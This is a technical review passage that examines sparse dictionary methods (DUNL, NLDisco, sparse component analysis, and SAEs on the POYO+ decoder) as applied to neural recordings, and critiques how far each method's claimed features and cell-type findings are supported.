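Tolooshams and colleagues first tested DUNL on simulated neurons. In one simulation, a neuron responded to two types of event, each occurring three times at random in a six-second trial. The researchers gave DUNL the number of events but not their times. After training on 25 trials, DUNL placed 80.2% of events within two 25-millisecond bins of their true times, and after 1,600 trials it placed 80.7%. Allowing an error of three bins raised these figures to 91.6% and 93.3%. More data barely helped, which suggests that noise within each trial limited accuracy. The test was easy in one respect, because the response strengths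 varied much less than real ones usually do, averaging 50 or 55 with a standard deviation of only 1.4.

The researchers also used a simulation to test whether the number of kernels can be inferred from the data. They simulated a thousand neurons responding to five types of event, then fitted between three and seven kernels. The error on held-out data stopped falling at about five kernels, and different training runs gave the most similar results at five. With more than five, some of the learned kernels were near copies of each other. The procedure is useful, but the five true kernels were perpendicular, which makes them easier to count than similar ones.

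The simulations also compared DUNL with other methods. LFADS, a sequential autoencoder, estimated firing rates well but used factors that spanned the whole trial. Sparse component analysis, which looks for factors that are active for only part of a trial, could not separate events whose timing varied from trial to trial. The method seqNMF, which looks for repeated sequences, recovered one of two kernels. These results show that DUNL suits brief events at unpredictable times, but the researchers generated the artificial data from DUNL's own model, so they don't establish that it suits real neurons better than the other methods do.

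### What the researchers fixed in advance

In the experiments on real neurons, the researchers supplied different amounts of information:

| Recording | What the researchers fixed | What DUNL learned |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes of 40 dopamine neurons | Times of cue and reward; one cue kernel and two reward kernels | Kernel shapes; response strengths |
| Calcium signals of 56 dopamine neurons | Times of cue and reward; three reward kernels, two of them coupled | Kernel shapes; response strengths |
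| Spikes of 10 thalamic neurons | One shared kernel and its starting shape; at most 18 events per trial | Event times; final kernel shape; response strengths |
| Spikes of 770 olfactory neurons | Times of odour pulses; one kernel per neuron | Kernel shapes; response strengths |
| Dopamine signals from 14 fibres | One kernel per fibre | Event times; kernel shapes; response strengths |

### Salience and value in dopamine neurons

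Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Earlier researchers had proposed that the response to a reward combines an early part that reflects salience (how noticeable the event is) with a later, overlapping part that reflects value. Only the value part would be a proper prediction error. Most studies average the spikes over a single time window, which mixes the two parts.

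Tolooshams and colleagues reanalysed spikes from 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of reward. On some trials an odour came 1.5 seconds before the reward and predicted its timing but not its size. DUNL learned three kernels of 600 milliseconds, shared by all neurons. Each kernel has only 24 values, one per 25-millisecond bin, so memorisation is a smaller danger than for an SAE with thousands of latents.

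The researchers did not give DUNL the reward sizes. One reward kernel came early, and its strength depended on whether the reward was expected but hardly changed with reward size. The other came later, and its strength rose with reward size, tracking it more closely than the average firing rate over the full 600 milliseconds did. This advantage was clear for unexpected rewards (p = 0.00006) and borderline for expected ones (p = 0.05). Excluding roughly the first 125 to 150 milliseconds made the average more informative, but DUNL still did better. The results were similar when each neuron had its own kernels, and when training used only 685 of the 8,786 recordings (each from one neuron on one trial).

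The paper calls this discovery "unbiased", but that seems too strong, because the researchers chose two reward kernels based on the earlier proposal. They also set the sparsity penalty to zero in this analysis, since they had supplied the event times. Both reward kernels start at the moment of reward on every trial, so sparsity does not help separate them.

Without sparsity, the spikes alone don't determine how a response splits into early and late components. Suppose a small reward produces strengths of 4 for the early kernel and 2 for the late one, and a large reward produces 4 and 8. Early strength is then independent of reward size. Now replace the late kernel with a mixture of the late shape plus half the early shape. Strengths of 3 and 2 reproduce the response to the small reward, and 0 and 8 reproduce the response to the large one. Rescaling the mixture to length one would change the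 numbers but not the pattern. The early component now shrinks as the reward grows, so it no longer looks like salience. DUNL required non-negative kernels here but let strengths take either sign, so it permits both descriptions, and they fit the spikes equally well.

Training evidently favours the paper's split into salience and value, since the same split appeared under several conditions. That makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't show that the neurons combine these two signals rather than some mixture of them. The better evidence is that the split agrees with earlier work on dopamine, although that work also guided the choice of model.

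The same problem affects the comparisons with other methods. PCA found one component that followed reward size and another that partly varied in the opposite direction. Non-negative matrix factorisation found shapes similar to DUNL's, but it could not capture the dips in firing after small rewards because its strengths could not be negative. Both LFADS factors carried information about value. A regression on ready-made response shapes did not separate salience from value either. Tolooshams and colleagues count these results against the methods because they lack the expected interpretation. But PCA, for example, may describe much the same variation along different axes, and agreement with the expected answer can't be the only test of which axes are right.

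The calcium recordings show how much the results depend on the model's structure. They cover 56 dopamine neurons in a similar task, with the odour three seconds before the reward. Calcium signals are so slow that the response to the odour had not died away when the reward came, so Tolooshams and colleagues used kernels four seconds long. Two reward kernels would each have mixed salience with value, so they used three, with separate ones for increases and decreases in value and a penalty for using both at once. They justified separating increases from decreases on the grounds that the calcium sensor's glow rises faster than it fades.

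Even then, the value component alone was no more informative about reward size than a simple four-second average. Only the sum of all the reward components did better (p = 0.008 for expected rewards, and a far smaller p for unexpected ones). Tolooshams and colleagues attribute this gain to removing the remaining odour response. This practical benefit doesn't depend on the salience and value labels, because a sum of strengths can be useful even if the individual parts are wrong.

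### Finding whisker movements without their times

The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex. In an older experiment, researchers moved a whisker of anaesthetised rats 16 times per trial, once every 125 milliseconds, while recording thalamic neurons. Tolooshams and colleagues selected 10 neurons from its 17 recorded pairs, leaving out unresponsive and very noisy ones. They did not give DUNL the times of the movements, and let it place up to 18 events in each trial.

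The researchers replaced the ordinary L1 penalty with group sparsity, which penalises each moment at which any neurons respond, based on the combined strength of their responses. The total penalty is therefore lower when neurons share event times than when each has its own. DUNL located the movements more accurately than a standard peak-finding program, where a detected event counted as correct if it fell within 10 milliseconds of the true time. Without group sparsity, the detected times were less reliable.

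On held-out trials, DUNL explained 16% of the variance in spike counts with 16 events and 18% with 18 events. A regression that received the true event times explained 11% with a fixed response strength and 15% with variable strengths. These percentages are low partly because the bins lasted only 5 milliseconds and contained few spikes. The comparison isn't quite even because DUNL can move its events to match the spikes on the trial it is describing, whereas the regression had to use the true event times and a kernel from an earlier study.

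The event times are the clearest discovery in the paper, because DUNL had to find them and the researchers could check them against the whisker stimulator. The kernel's shape is weaker evidence. Tolooshams and colleagues report that it suggests the neurons encode whisker velocity, as earlier studies had found, but they used the stimulus velocity as the kernel's starting shape. Starting from a random shape would be a better test.

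### Odour pulses in the olfactory cortex

In nature, odours reach an animal in brief, irregular puffs. Averaging over trials can't reveal how a neuron responds to one puff if the timing of the puffs varies between trials. Tolooshams and colleagues recorded 770 neurons in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, in three mice that received 50-millisecond odour pulses at random moments. They supplied the pulse times and let DUNL learn one kernel per neuron. They then clustered the kernels into four groups, of which three showed increased firing with different time courses and one showed reduced firing.

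The variety of responses is well supported, but the division into four groups is partly a choice. The researchers repeated the clustering on random subsets of 90% of the neurons and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three, four and five groups scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, and only six scored clearly lower, at 0.77.

Boero, Wu and colleagues (2026) then used DUNL in a study of behaviour, *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*. Several of them had also worked on DUNL, so this is not independent confirmation. Mice received a random series of odour pulses over five seconds and licked one of two spouts to report whether there had been few (eight or fewer) or many (nine or more). They gave more weight to pulses that arrived while they were breathing in.

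DUNL estimated how strongly each neuron responded to each pulse. On average, a neuron responded to about half the pulses, and each pulse activated about half the recorded neurons, but not the same half each time. Responses were weaker when the previous pulse had come less than a second earlier. About half the neurons responded equally at every stage of the breathing cycle, while the others' responses varied with the stage to differing degrees. Boero and colleagues concluded that cortical neurons respond unpredictably to individual pulses, so only a population can represent each pulse reliably.

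The figure of one half is uncertain. Boero and colleagues warn that 50-millisecond bins may affect estimates of how sparse the responses are. Chance could also produce much of the effect. If a neuron responds to every pulse with 0.7 extra spikes on average, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, it will fire no extra spikes on about half the pulses. DUNL may then record missed pulses even though the neuron's underlying response never changed. A sparsity penalty would add to these misses by setting weak responses to zero. Either way, a population of neurons is still needed, because a downstream area receives only the spikes. The paper's other main finding, that these neurons carry the incoming evidence but don't add it up over the trial, rests mostly on plain spike counts and doesn't depend on DUNL.

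### Dopamine signals in a freely moving mouse

The least structured data came from a mouse that explored objects in a box for 90 minutes. Fourteen optical fibres recorded the axons (output branches) of dopamine neurons in different parts of the striatum, a region involved in movement and reward. There were no timed events to supply, so Tolooshams and colleagues let DUNL find the event times and one kernel for each fibre. The kernels were broader in the ventral (lower) striatum than in the dorsal (upper) part, as other researchers had reported from structured tasks.

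The paper also reports that DUNL, when run on a control channel that carried no brain signal, yields an unstructured kernel with strengths at or near zero. This check is valuable because a method that returned a structured kernel from any input would be worthless here. Still, the recording covers one session in one animal, and agreement with known differences in width doesn't establish what the detected events were.

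In a conference abstract, *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether dopamine axons in the ventral striatum carry only value signals, while those in the dorsal striatum also carry signals about other events, such as movement and threat. They varied the number of kernels and the level of sparsity and compared the reconstruction errors. The most stable fit used one kernel for the ventral striatum and two for the dorsal striatum.

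That pattern fits their hypothesis, but a kernel represents the shape of a response, which may not correspond to a single variable. Value and threat could produce responses of the same shape and share a kernel, and one variable could need two kernels if its responses were sometimes short and sometimes long. To connect the kernels to movement or threat, researchers would have to compare the detected events with video of the mouse's behavior, ideally in several animals.

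### Origins of the method and the question of true components

DUNL grew out of earlier work on convolutional sparse autoencoders, not out of the use of SAEs on language models. Tolooshams, Dey and Ba published a convolutional sparse autoencoder in 2018, and a 2020 paper by Tolooshams, Song and colleagues extended the approach to spike counts. Tolooshams presented a forerunner of DUNL, *Unsupervised sparse deconvolutional learning of features driving neural activity*, at a neuroscience conference in March 2022, before Conjecture's SAE experiments and the 2023 papers on language models. Ba also notes that SAEs became popular for language models after this work. DUNL and the SAEs used on language models seem to have developed in parallel from older sparse coding.

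This group's ideas have since spread to AI. According to *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a project page from the CRISP group, Ba's laboratory, Costa and others developed MP-SAE, which unrolls a different sparse solver to find hierarchical features in artificial networks. Members of the DUNL team have also applied AI tools to brain recordings. In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) translate mouse spikes into the activity of an image model and apply that model's SAE, without using kernels or events.

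In the essay, Ba raises the central question about both DUNL and language-model SAEs: "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?" People usually have to label the components afterwards, and a sensible label doesn't prove that a component is real. Ba proposes studying brains and AI systems as they work on puzzles and games, whose rules would narrow the possible explanations.

Changing one proposed component at a time would be a more direct test for the dopamine neurons. An experimenter could make the reward valve click louder while keeping the reward the same. If the labels are right, the early component should get stronger and the late one should stay the same.

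## Population spiking data: many sparse features or a few sparse factors

DUNL's kernels describe how responses unfold in time, so they give little information about how many features a population of neurons carries jointly. Two other methods look for directions in the joint activity of many neurons. Both rely on sparsity, but they are based on opposite assumptions about the number of directions. NLDisco (Neural Latent Discovery) borrows its models from AI interpretability, where dictionaries usually have more directions than units. Sparse component analysis (SCA), which neuroscientists developed largely on recordings from the motor cortex, looks for far fewer factors than neurons. A factor is a signal that many neurons share, and it plays the same role as a latent.

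### NLDisco: from spike counts to named latents

Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina presented NLDisco in *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. They argue that many existing models of population activity predict behaviour well but have latents that nobody can interpret. According to the *NLDisco* tutorial, the pipeline uses SAEs to find latents that correspond to specific variables in the animal's behaviour or surroundings.

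Before applying an SAE to spikes, researchers must count each neuron's spikes in short time bins. Wider bins average out more of the chance variation in the counts but merge events that occur close together. In the simplest design, the decoder reconstructs the same counts from the latents. The paper's abstract uses the broader term "sparse encoder-decoder models", which also covers designs where the decoder predicts something else, such as activity in a second brain area.

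The dictionary's size and sparsity determine how much data each latent gets. Suppose an hour-long recording of 200 neurons is divided into 50-millisecond bins. If the dictionary has 1,000 latents and 10 are active per bin, the average latent is active in 1% of the bins, or 36 seconds of the hour. That may be enough to learn a feature for an action the animal repeats hundreds of times. A feature that is present for only two seconds appears in just 40 bins, and its direction has 200 entries to learn.

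A latent can appear to match a behaviour even when it is barely selective for it or the match is due to chance. If a mouse is turning left in 75% of the bins where a latent is active, but also in 60% of all bins, the latent is barely selective for left turns. With 1,000 latents and 20 behavioural variables, there are 20,000 possible matches, so some will look good by chance, especially because both spikes and behaviour drift slowly over a session. One way to estimate how many matches arise by chance is to shift the behavioural record by several minutes relative to the spikes and repeat the search.

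Pouget and colleagues report that NLDisco recovered the true features of a synthetic dataset. Their abstract includes no results from real neurons. The synthetic test is a necessary first step, but it can't show what NLDisco would return if the data had no sparse features, for instance if a few smooth signals drove every neuron. Many neuroscientists think the motor cortex works roughly that way.

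### The objective of sparse component analysis

*Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, published in *Neuron* in 2026 under a different title) starts from the idea that a brain area performs several computations and combines them flexibly. Preparing a reach and executing it are two such computations. They are not always active together, because preparation can be long or short and an animal can cancel a movement it has prepared. Most neurons in the motor cortex take part in both.

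SCA minimises

$$\lVert W(X-XUV)\rVert_F^2+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}\lVert XU\rVert_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\lVert VV^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2,$$

leaving out constant offsets. $X$ has one row per moment and one column per neuron. $U$ converts the neurons' activity into $K$ factors, $XU$, and each row of $V$ is the direction of one factor in activity space, with length one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The weights in $W$ keep periods of high firing, such as the movement itself, from dominating it. The second term is an L1 penalty like the one in an SAE. The entries of $VV^{\top}$ are the overlaps between pairs of directions, so the third term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. SCA has no ReLU, which means that a factor can be negative, for example for reaches to the left and positive for reaches to the right.

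The sparsity term is needed because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the factors. Suppose two computations are active at different times, so the factors are (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Rotating both axes by 45 degrees, and the directions in $V$ to match, reproduces the neurons' activity equally well, but both factors now have a size of 0.71 at every moment, and the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41. In a simulation with two partly overlapping processes, the journal-club post *Sparse component analysis* rotated PCA's factors to the sparsest position, which raised their average correlation with the true factors from about 0.63 to 0.85.

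This works only if the computations don't overlap too much. Suppose two processes of strength 1 each last 100 milliseconds and overlap for $\tau$ of them. With the true factors, the penalty totals 200. After the 45-degree rotation, each millisecond with any activity adds 1.41 to the penalty, even when both processes are active, because a single rotated factor then represents both. The total is $1.41\,(200-\tau)$, which falls below 200 once $\tau$ exceeds about 58 milliseconds. Beyond that point, SCA returns one factor for what the processes have in common and another for their difference. Zimnik and colleagues find this limit acceptable, since it may be unclear whether two processes that nearly always coincide are separate at all. The same bias caused the L1 penalty to favor the wrong answer in the example with two neurons and three features.

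### Reaching and cycling monkeys

In the first experiment, monkeys held a hand at a central point, saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached, held the new position and returned when they chose. Zimnik and colleagues fit SCA with eight factors and gave it no information about the stages of the task. Three factors were active mainly before movement, three during movement and two while the hand held its position. PCA's factors explained almost exactly the same share of the variance as SCA's, but they mixed the stages, as single neurons did.

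The researchers then compared these factors with those from a method that was given the stages. If SCA had separated preparation, movement and posture cleanly, the other method's factors for a single stage should be enough to reconstruct each SCA factor. On average, a single stage's factors explained 93% of the variance of an SCA factor, compared with 79% for PCA factors and 72% for random rotations of them. Another check used only the waiting period, when preparatory activity is thought to stay steady. During this period, SCA's factors were no more concentrated in time than PCA's (p = 0.68), so the sparsity penalty did not create stages where none were expected.

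Some older methods came close to SCA. On a measure of how far each factor was confined to one stage, SCA scored 1.30 and independent component analysis scored 1.05. PCA scored 1.12 when followed by a non-standard varimax rotation, which turns the axes to make the factors sparser. Non-negative matrix factorisation also scored 1.30, but it explained much less of the variance because its factors cannot go below zero. SCA therefore has a modest advantage on these data, and Zimnik and colleagues recommend the rotated PCA as a fast approximation.

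When monkeys turned a hand pedal for between half a cycle and seven cycles, SCA again returned factors for preparation, steady movement and posture. It also returned a group that became active about half a second before the animal stopped. Four-cycle and seven-cycle movements used the same factors and differed only in how long the steady-movement factors stayed active. It is still unclear whether the stopping factors reflect preparation to stop or the act of stopping, and Zimnik and colleagues say a new experiment is needed to find out.

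The most informative data for the comparison with superposition come from monkeys that pedalled with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most of the 586 neurons were active for either arm, but SCA found almost entirely separate sets of factors for the two arms, and both sets became active when both arms moved. Neurons that respond to both arms have mixed selectivity, but this is not superposition, because the factors' directions are nearly perpendicular and there are far fewer factors than neurons. A few factors were active only when both arms moved, so the activity during two-armed pedalling was not exactly the sum of the activity for each arm alone.

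### Worms and an artificial network

Zimnik and colleagues also applied SCA to calcium recordings from eight male *C. elegans* during mating, with 49 to 54 neurons per worm. The worm's neurons are the same in every animal, and biologists know what many of them do. The average correlation between a factor and the behaviour it matched best was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA. The factors for turning relied heavily on the neuron PVV, which is known to drive turning, so this is a good external check on the method. However, neurons in this part of the worm's brain are so specialised that a researcher could have learned much the same by studying them one at a time.

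The last dataset came from an artificial network trained on fifteen small tasks, such as remembering a direction and later reporting that direction or its opposite. Its units were active across many tasks. One SCA factor tracked whichever stimulus mattered for the task, another tracked the direction the network would eventually report, and a third changed suddenly at the signal to respond. Zimnik and colleagues call the strategy they infer from these factors "putative". Because the network is artificial, researchers could run a stronger test by removing a factor from its activity and seeing which tasks fail.

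### How few is "a few"?

The number of factors partly depends on the experiment. Studies of reaching often put the dimensionality of motor cortex activity at about 10 to 12. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in another, pooled over sessions, while the animals pressed a handle to track a moving target. Although the task involved force in only one direction, explaining 90% of the variance took more than 75 principal components, compared with four for the motor neurons that drive the muscle fibres. Using SCA, the researchers concluded that groups of factors were active only when the animal needed a particular control strategy.

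This makes the motor cortex look somewhat more like what NLDisco's models assume, with many signals that are each active only occasionally. But 75 dimensions are far fewer than a thousand neurons, and PCA could not have found more dimensions than neurons. Conjecture gave this limit as the reason for using overcomplete dictionaries in AI, since a method that finds at most $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space cannot separate more than $n$ features.

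The number of factors needed also depends on whether the model relates factors to neural activity linearly. Zimnik and colleagues built a nonlinear version of SCA, which they describe as a sparse autoencoder with added penalties for overlapping directions. On the one-armed pedalling data, it needed 10 factors to explain 70% of the variance in held-out data, while the linear version needed 40. One reason is that many neurons follow the pedalling rhythm but can't fire below zero, so their response curves flatten there, and a linear model needs extra factors to reproduce the flat part. A large linear dictionary could likewise contain many directions that reflect the shape of the neurons' responses rather than additional features.

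### What each method would miss

Suppose first that the neurons carry many rare features. A feature present 1% of the time contributes about 25 times less variance than an equally strong one present half the time. With a few dozen factors at most, SCA would drop such features or merge them with others. The monkey analyses also averaged activity over repeated trials, which removes anything that doesn't happen at the same point in each trial.

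Fitting SCA with more factors than neurons would not solve the problem, because its encoder is linear. If 400 directions share a space of 100 neurons, their typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.087, which is small enough that the orthogonality penalty alone would not rule out superposition. But with five features active at strength 1, a linear readout of an absent feature has interference of about 0.2, and the same happens for hundreds of absent features at once. An SAE can remove most of this interference by setting everything below a threshold to zero, which a linear encoder cannot do.

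An SAE can produce interpretable latents even when a few continuous factors generate the activity. During steady pedalling, for example, two factors could trace a circle, one following the sine of the pedal's angle and the other its cosine. An SAE with twelve latents spaced evenly around the circle, one active at a time, would explain about 98% of the variance. Each latent would have a sensible label for its twelfth of the cycle, such as "hand at the top" or "hand moving down", and ablating it would damage the reconstruction of only that part. The latents would pass the usual tests of interpretability, so a researcher would count twelve features even though two factors are enough to describe the activity.

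Zimnik and colleagues saw a milder form of this splitting. When they removed SCA's orthogonality term and asked for many factors, outward and return reaches received largely separate factors, although a direct comparison showed that the two movements share many dimensions. Independent component analysis, which also doesn't require perpendicular directions, had the same problem. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular, so NLDisco would need another way to prevent the splitting. But if two real computations use overlapping directions, SCA's orthogonality penalty biases its estimates toward perpendicular directions.

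Some brain areas may have many sparse features and others a few sparse factors. Zimnik and colleagues don't expect SCA to be particularly insightful where sparse coding dominates. The theoretical paper *Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives both distributed and one-neuron-per-variable codes from a single model of sparse variables. If there are too few neurons for the variables, the best code spreads each variable over many neurons but still allows the variables to be recovered. If there are enough neurons, and their activity can't be negative, single neurons should correspond to single variables. The motor cortex seems to fit neither case, because it has many more neurons than known factors, yet its individual neurons reflect a mix of factors. Perhaps its factors are not sparse enough for the theory to apply.

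An overcomplete dictionary could also be right for a recording even if it is wrong for the brain area as a whole. An area with a million neurons can represent 1,000 features along perpendicular directions, but a recording of 200 of those neurons may contain signals from more than 200 of the features.

### What a direct comparison would need

No one has yet published a comparison of NLDisco and SCA on the same recording. Their supporters have tested them on different data and by different standards, so the results so far can't settle the matter.

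Reconstruction error would be a poor way to decide between many sparse features and a few sparse factors. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of compressing spike recordings on ten public datasets. One method, compressed sensing, here mixes the spikes by a fixed random rule and learns nothing about their structure. It reconstructed spikes about as well as the best learned methods, but a linear readout of its compressed signal recovered little about the animals' behaviour. Across all the methods, reconstruction quality had no clear relationship with how well behaviour could be decoded.

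A fair test would give both methods the same single-trial data in the same bins and vary the number of directions from a handful to several times the number of neurons. It would also run both methods on artificial data with the same correlations between neurons but no sparse structure, to measure how many convincing latents each produces anyway. If the neurons carry many rare features, enlarging the dictionary beyond the number of neurons should keep improving predictions for new trials, and by more than in the artificial data. The added latents should also match events that smaller dictionaries miss. If a few factors generate the activity, the improvement should level off early, and the added latents should divide up the same few dimensions, as in the pedalling example. Similar latents would also have to reappear when researchers retrain the model.

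Researchers could start with the two-armed pedalling data, fitting both methods to trials with one arm and testing them on trials with both. A method that has found the parts the brain reuses should describe the two-armed trials with the directions it has already learned, except for the small share of activity specific to using both arms. Twelve latents that divide up the left arm's cycle might also pass this test, so researchers should have the monkeys pedal at new speeds or change direction midway, and check whether the latents still correspond to the same moments of the movement.

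## Networks trained on brain recordings: sparse autoencoders on a calcium-imaging decoder and on EEG models

An SAE fitted to a single recording can learn only from the neurons and minutes in that recording. A network trained on hundreds of recordings maps every subject's activity onto the same internal units, so an SAE fitted to those units can draw on all the recordings. The resulting dictionary describes the network rather than the brain. Researchers have tried this on a network that decodes calcium signals from mouse visual cortex and on several networks trained on human EEG.

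### An SAE at the output of POYO+

Azabou, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions*, built POYO+ to decode what a mouse was seeing and doing from its neural activity. They trained it on the Allen Brain Observatory, public calcium-imaging recordings of more than 100,000 neurons in six visual areas of 256 mice. The mice watched moving stripes, photographs and films. POYO+ learned twelve tasks at once, such as predicting the direction of the stripes or the mouse's running speed. Pooling sessions matters because half of them had fewer than 62 neurons, and some had only five.

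The network learns a list of numbers for each neuron, combines it with the neuron's activity at each moment, and condenses the whole recording into a smaller set of summaries. To get a prediction, researchers send it a query that specifies the task, the session and the time. The answer is a vector

$$y = q_{\text{task}} + s_{\text{session}} + r,$$

where $q_{\text{task}}$ and $s_{\text{session}}$ are vectors that the network has learned for that task and that recording session, and $r$ is what it retrieves from the neural activity. A linear layer then converts $y$ into the prediction, for example eight scores for eight directions.

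In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues placed a TopK autoencoder with 192 latents between $y$, which had 64 units in their version, and the linear layers. Training has already pushed $y$ to separate the eight directions in a way that a linear layer can decode, so an SAE at this point could find direction-specific latents whether or not the visual cortex has a separate direction in activity space for each of the eight.

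Freeman and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 active latents. The best version had 20 and explained 88.5% of the variance in $y$. When they fed the reconstruction to the linear layers in place of $y$, accuracy fell from about 45% to just above 40%, both for the direction of the stripes and for their temporal frequency (how many stripes pass a point each second). Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for temporal frequency. For predictions of running speed, R² fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

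The SAE therefore kept most of the useful information, but allowing 20 active latents is a loose constraint when the layer has only 64 units. A comparison with the 20 strongest principal components would show how much this result depends on the SAE. The training procedure is slightly unclear, because the main text describes a loss without a sparsity penalty while the appendix lists an L1 term, which would shrink the latents.

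### How selective are the latents?

Freeman and colleagues tested what the latents respond to using the moving stripes and recordings from V1 only. The stripes had eight directions and five temporal frequencies, and the researchers mapped how strongly each latent responded to each of the 40 combinations. The median latent responded to 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for the network's original units. One cluster of 14 latents responded almost only to stripes moving at 270°.

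However, these maps use the probabilities that POYO+ assigned to each direction and frequency on trials where it was confident, not the stimuli the mice saw. The latents feed straight into the layer that computes those probabilities, so a latent that pushes the output towards 270° will look tuned to 270° even when the network is wrong. Suppose a latent is active on 100 confident trials and the network predicts 270° on all of them, but the stripes moved that way on only 60. A map based on predictions would show perfect selectivity instead of the 60% that the real stimulus would give. The dataset includes the real stimulus for every trial, so researchers could easily redo the maps.

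The comparison with the original units is also uneven. TopK lets only 20 of the 192 latents be active at once, so the average latent is inactive about 90% of the time regardless of what the dictionary has learned, while the original units have no such limit. The maps also use the absolute value of the activity, so an original unit that goes up for leftward motion and down for rightward motion will appear to respond to both, even though the sign of its activity distinguishes them. An SAE could split that unit into two latents, each covering half the map, without finding anything new.

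Even at face value, the latents are not very selective. A share of 0.4 is 16 of the 40 combinations, whereas a latent that responded to one direction at every frequency would cover five.

A natural control would keep the TopK rule but replace the learned directions with random ones. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) ran this control on six networks trained on heart recordings. For each of 49 clinical measurements, such as heart rate, it found the latent that tracked the measurement best, then checked the correlation on new patients. Correlations for learned latents averaged roughly 0.27 to 0.35. They were only 0.034 to 0.088 higher than for random directions, depending on the network, so random directions gave most of the same correlation.

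Duan and Qiu also trained each SAE three times from different random starting points. Even in the network with the most repeatable latents, the average similarity between matched directions exceeded chance by only 0.37, on a scale where identical directions have a similarity of 1. The spaces spanned by the most active directions overlapped much more, by up to 0.76. Retraining therefore tended to find similar spaces but divide them along different axes. Freeman and colleagues trained between eight and twelve SAEs for some of their analyses and saw similar overall effects in each, but this doesn't show that the SAEs learned the same latents.

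### Cell types as a property of the recording

POYO+ never received information about cell types. Even so, *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, could use the 64 original units to distinguish two types of inhibitory neuron (VIP and SST, named after the molecules they produce). The classifier did nearly as well with the latents. The paper also reports that individual latents responded selectively to one type.

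Before anyone added an SAE, Azabou and colleagues had identified the genetic type of the recorded neurons with 68% accuracy by applying a linear classifier to POYO+'s internal activity, averaged over each session. The activity therefore already contained this information, which the SAE may concentrate in fewer units.

It is less clear what the information reflects. The Allen researchers bred mice in which only chosen populations of neurons make the calcium sensor, as *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains, so cell type is fixed within a session, while the direction of the stripes changes from trial to trial. The vector $y$ includes $s_{\text{session}}$, which is also fixed within a session. A latent that identifies SST recordings could therefore be responding to $s_{\text{session}}$ rather than to the neurons' current activity. Freeman and colleagues tested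 their classifier on sessions it had not seen, so it can't just have memorised which session was which. But the session vectors of SST recordings may resemble one another, for example because they help the network compensate for the same kind of weak signal. Repeating the analysis after subtracting $s_{\text{session}}$ from $y$ would help settle this.

Freeman and colleagues then tested whether the latents reflect known biology. They expected VIP neurons to be strongly tuned to direction and SST neurons to be weakly tuned. They fitted another logistic regression to predict the direction of the stripes from the latents, and treated negative weights as signs of inhibition. In all eight SAEs, negative weights were more numerous and larger in magnitude for the latents associated with VIP than for those associated with SST.

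A negative weight is poor evidence of inhibition, because it only means that activity in a latent makes the classifier less likely to choose a given direction. A latent that responds to upward motion will usually have negative weights for several other directions, even if no neuron fires below its baseline.

The biological expectation is also doubtful for these stimuli. Freeman and colleagues cite *VIP interneurons in mouse primary visual cortex selectively enhance responses* (Millman, Ocker and colleagues, 2020), which found that VIP neurons strongly prefer front-to-back motion, but only when the stripes are faint, with a contrast below 20%. High-contrast stripes suppressed many VIP neurons whichever way the stripes moved. The experiments behind the POYO+ data used high-contrast stripes, and Azabou and colleagues note that these suppress VIP neurons. If the suppression is the same for every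 direction, it can't help a classifier tell directions apart. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* likewise reports little or no direction preference in the VIP neurons of lightly anaesthetised mice, with an average selectivity of 0.16 compared with 0.34 for excitatory neurons.

POYO+ also decodes direction poorly from inhibitory neurons. On new mice, after some further training, it identified the direction on 32% of trials when the labelled neurons were inhibitory and on 63% when they were excitatory. The difference between VIP and SST latents might therefore come from how the network handles weak signals.

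### Ablating a decoder and intervening in a brain

Freeman and colleagues call their ablation results causal. When they zeroed the latents tuned to 0°, POYO+ became much worse at recognising stripes moving at 0° and hardly worse at the other directions. This held on average across twelve SAEs, and it shows that the output layer relies on those latents.

The cell-type ablation supports a narrower claim, because POYO+ has no output for cell type and the researchers had to add a classifier to predict it. Setting the SST-associated latents to zero lowered this classifier's accuracy on SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and left its accuracy on VIP recordings statistically unchanged. The researchers also chose which latents to zero by looking at the weights in a classifier of the same kind.

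Simple arithmetic can then produce the selective effect. Suppose a classifier starts at -1.5, adds 2 if latent A is active and 1 if latent B is active, and outputs "SST" when the total is above zero and "VIP" otherwise. An SST sample with both latents active scores 1.5. Ablating latent A lowers the score to -0.5, which changes the output to "VIP". A VIP sample with neither latent active scores -1.5 before and after the ablation. The ablation therefore confirms that the classifier used latent A, which was already clear from the weights.

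SST accuracy did not collapse completely, which Freeman and colleagues attribute to some latents carrying information about both cell types. They also write that the original units don't allow such precise interventions, but they don't report ablating those units or an equal number of random latents. A fair comparison would remove the one direction in the 64 units' activations that best separates SST from VIP. This doesn't require an SAE and might work just as well.

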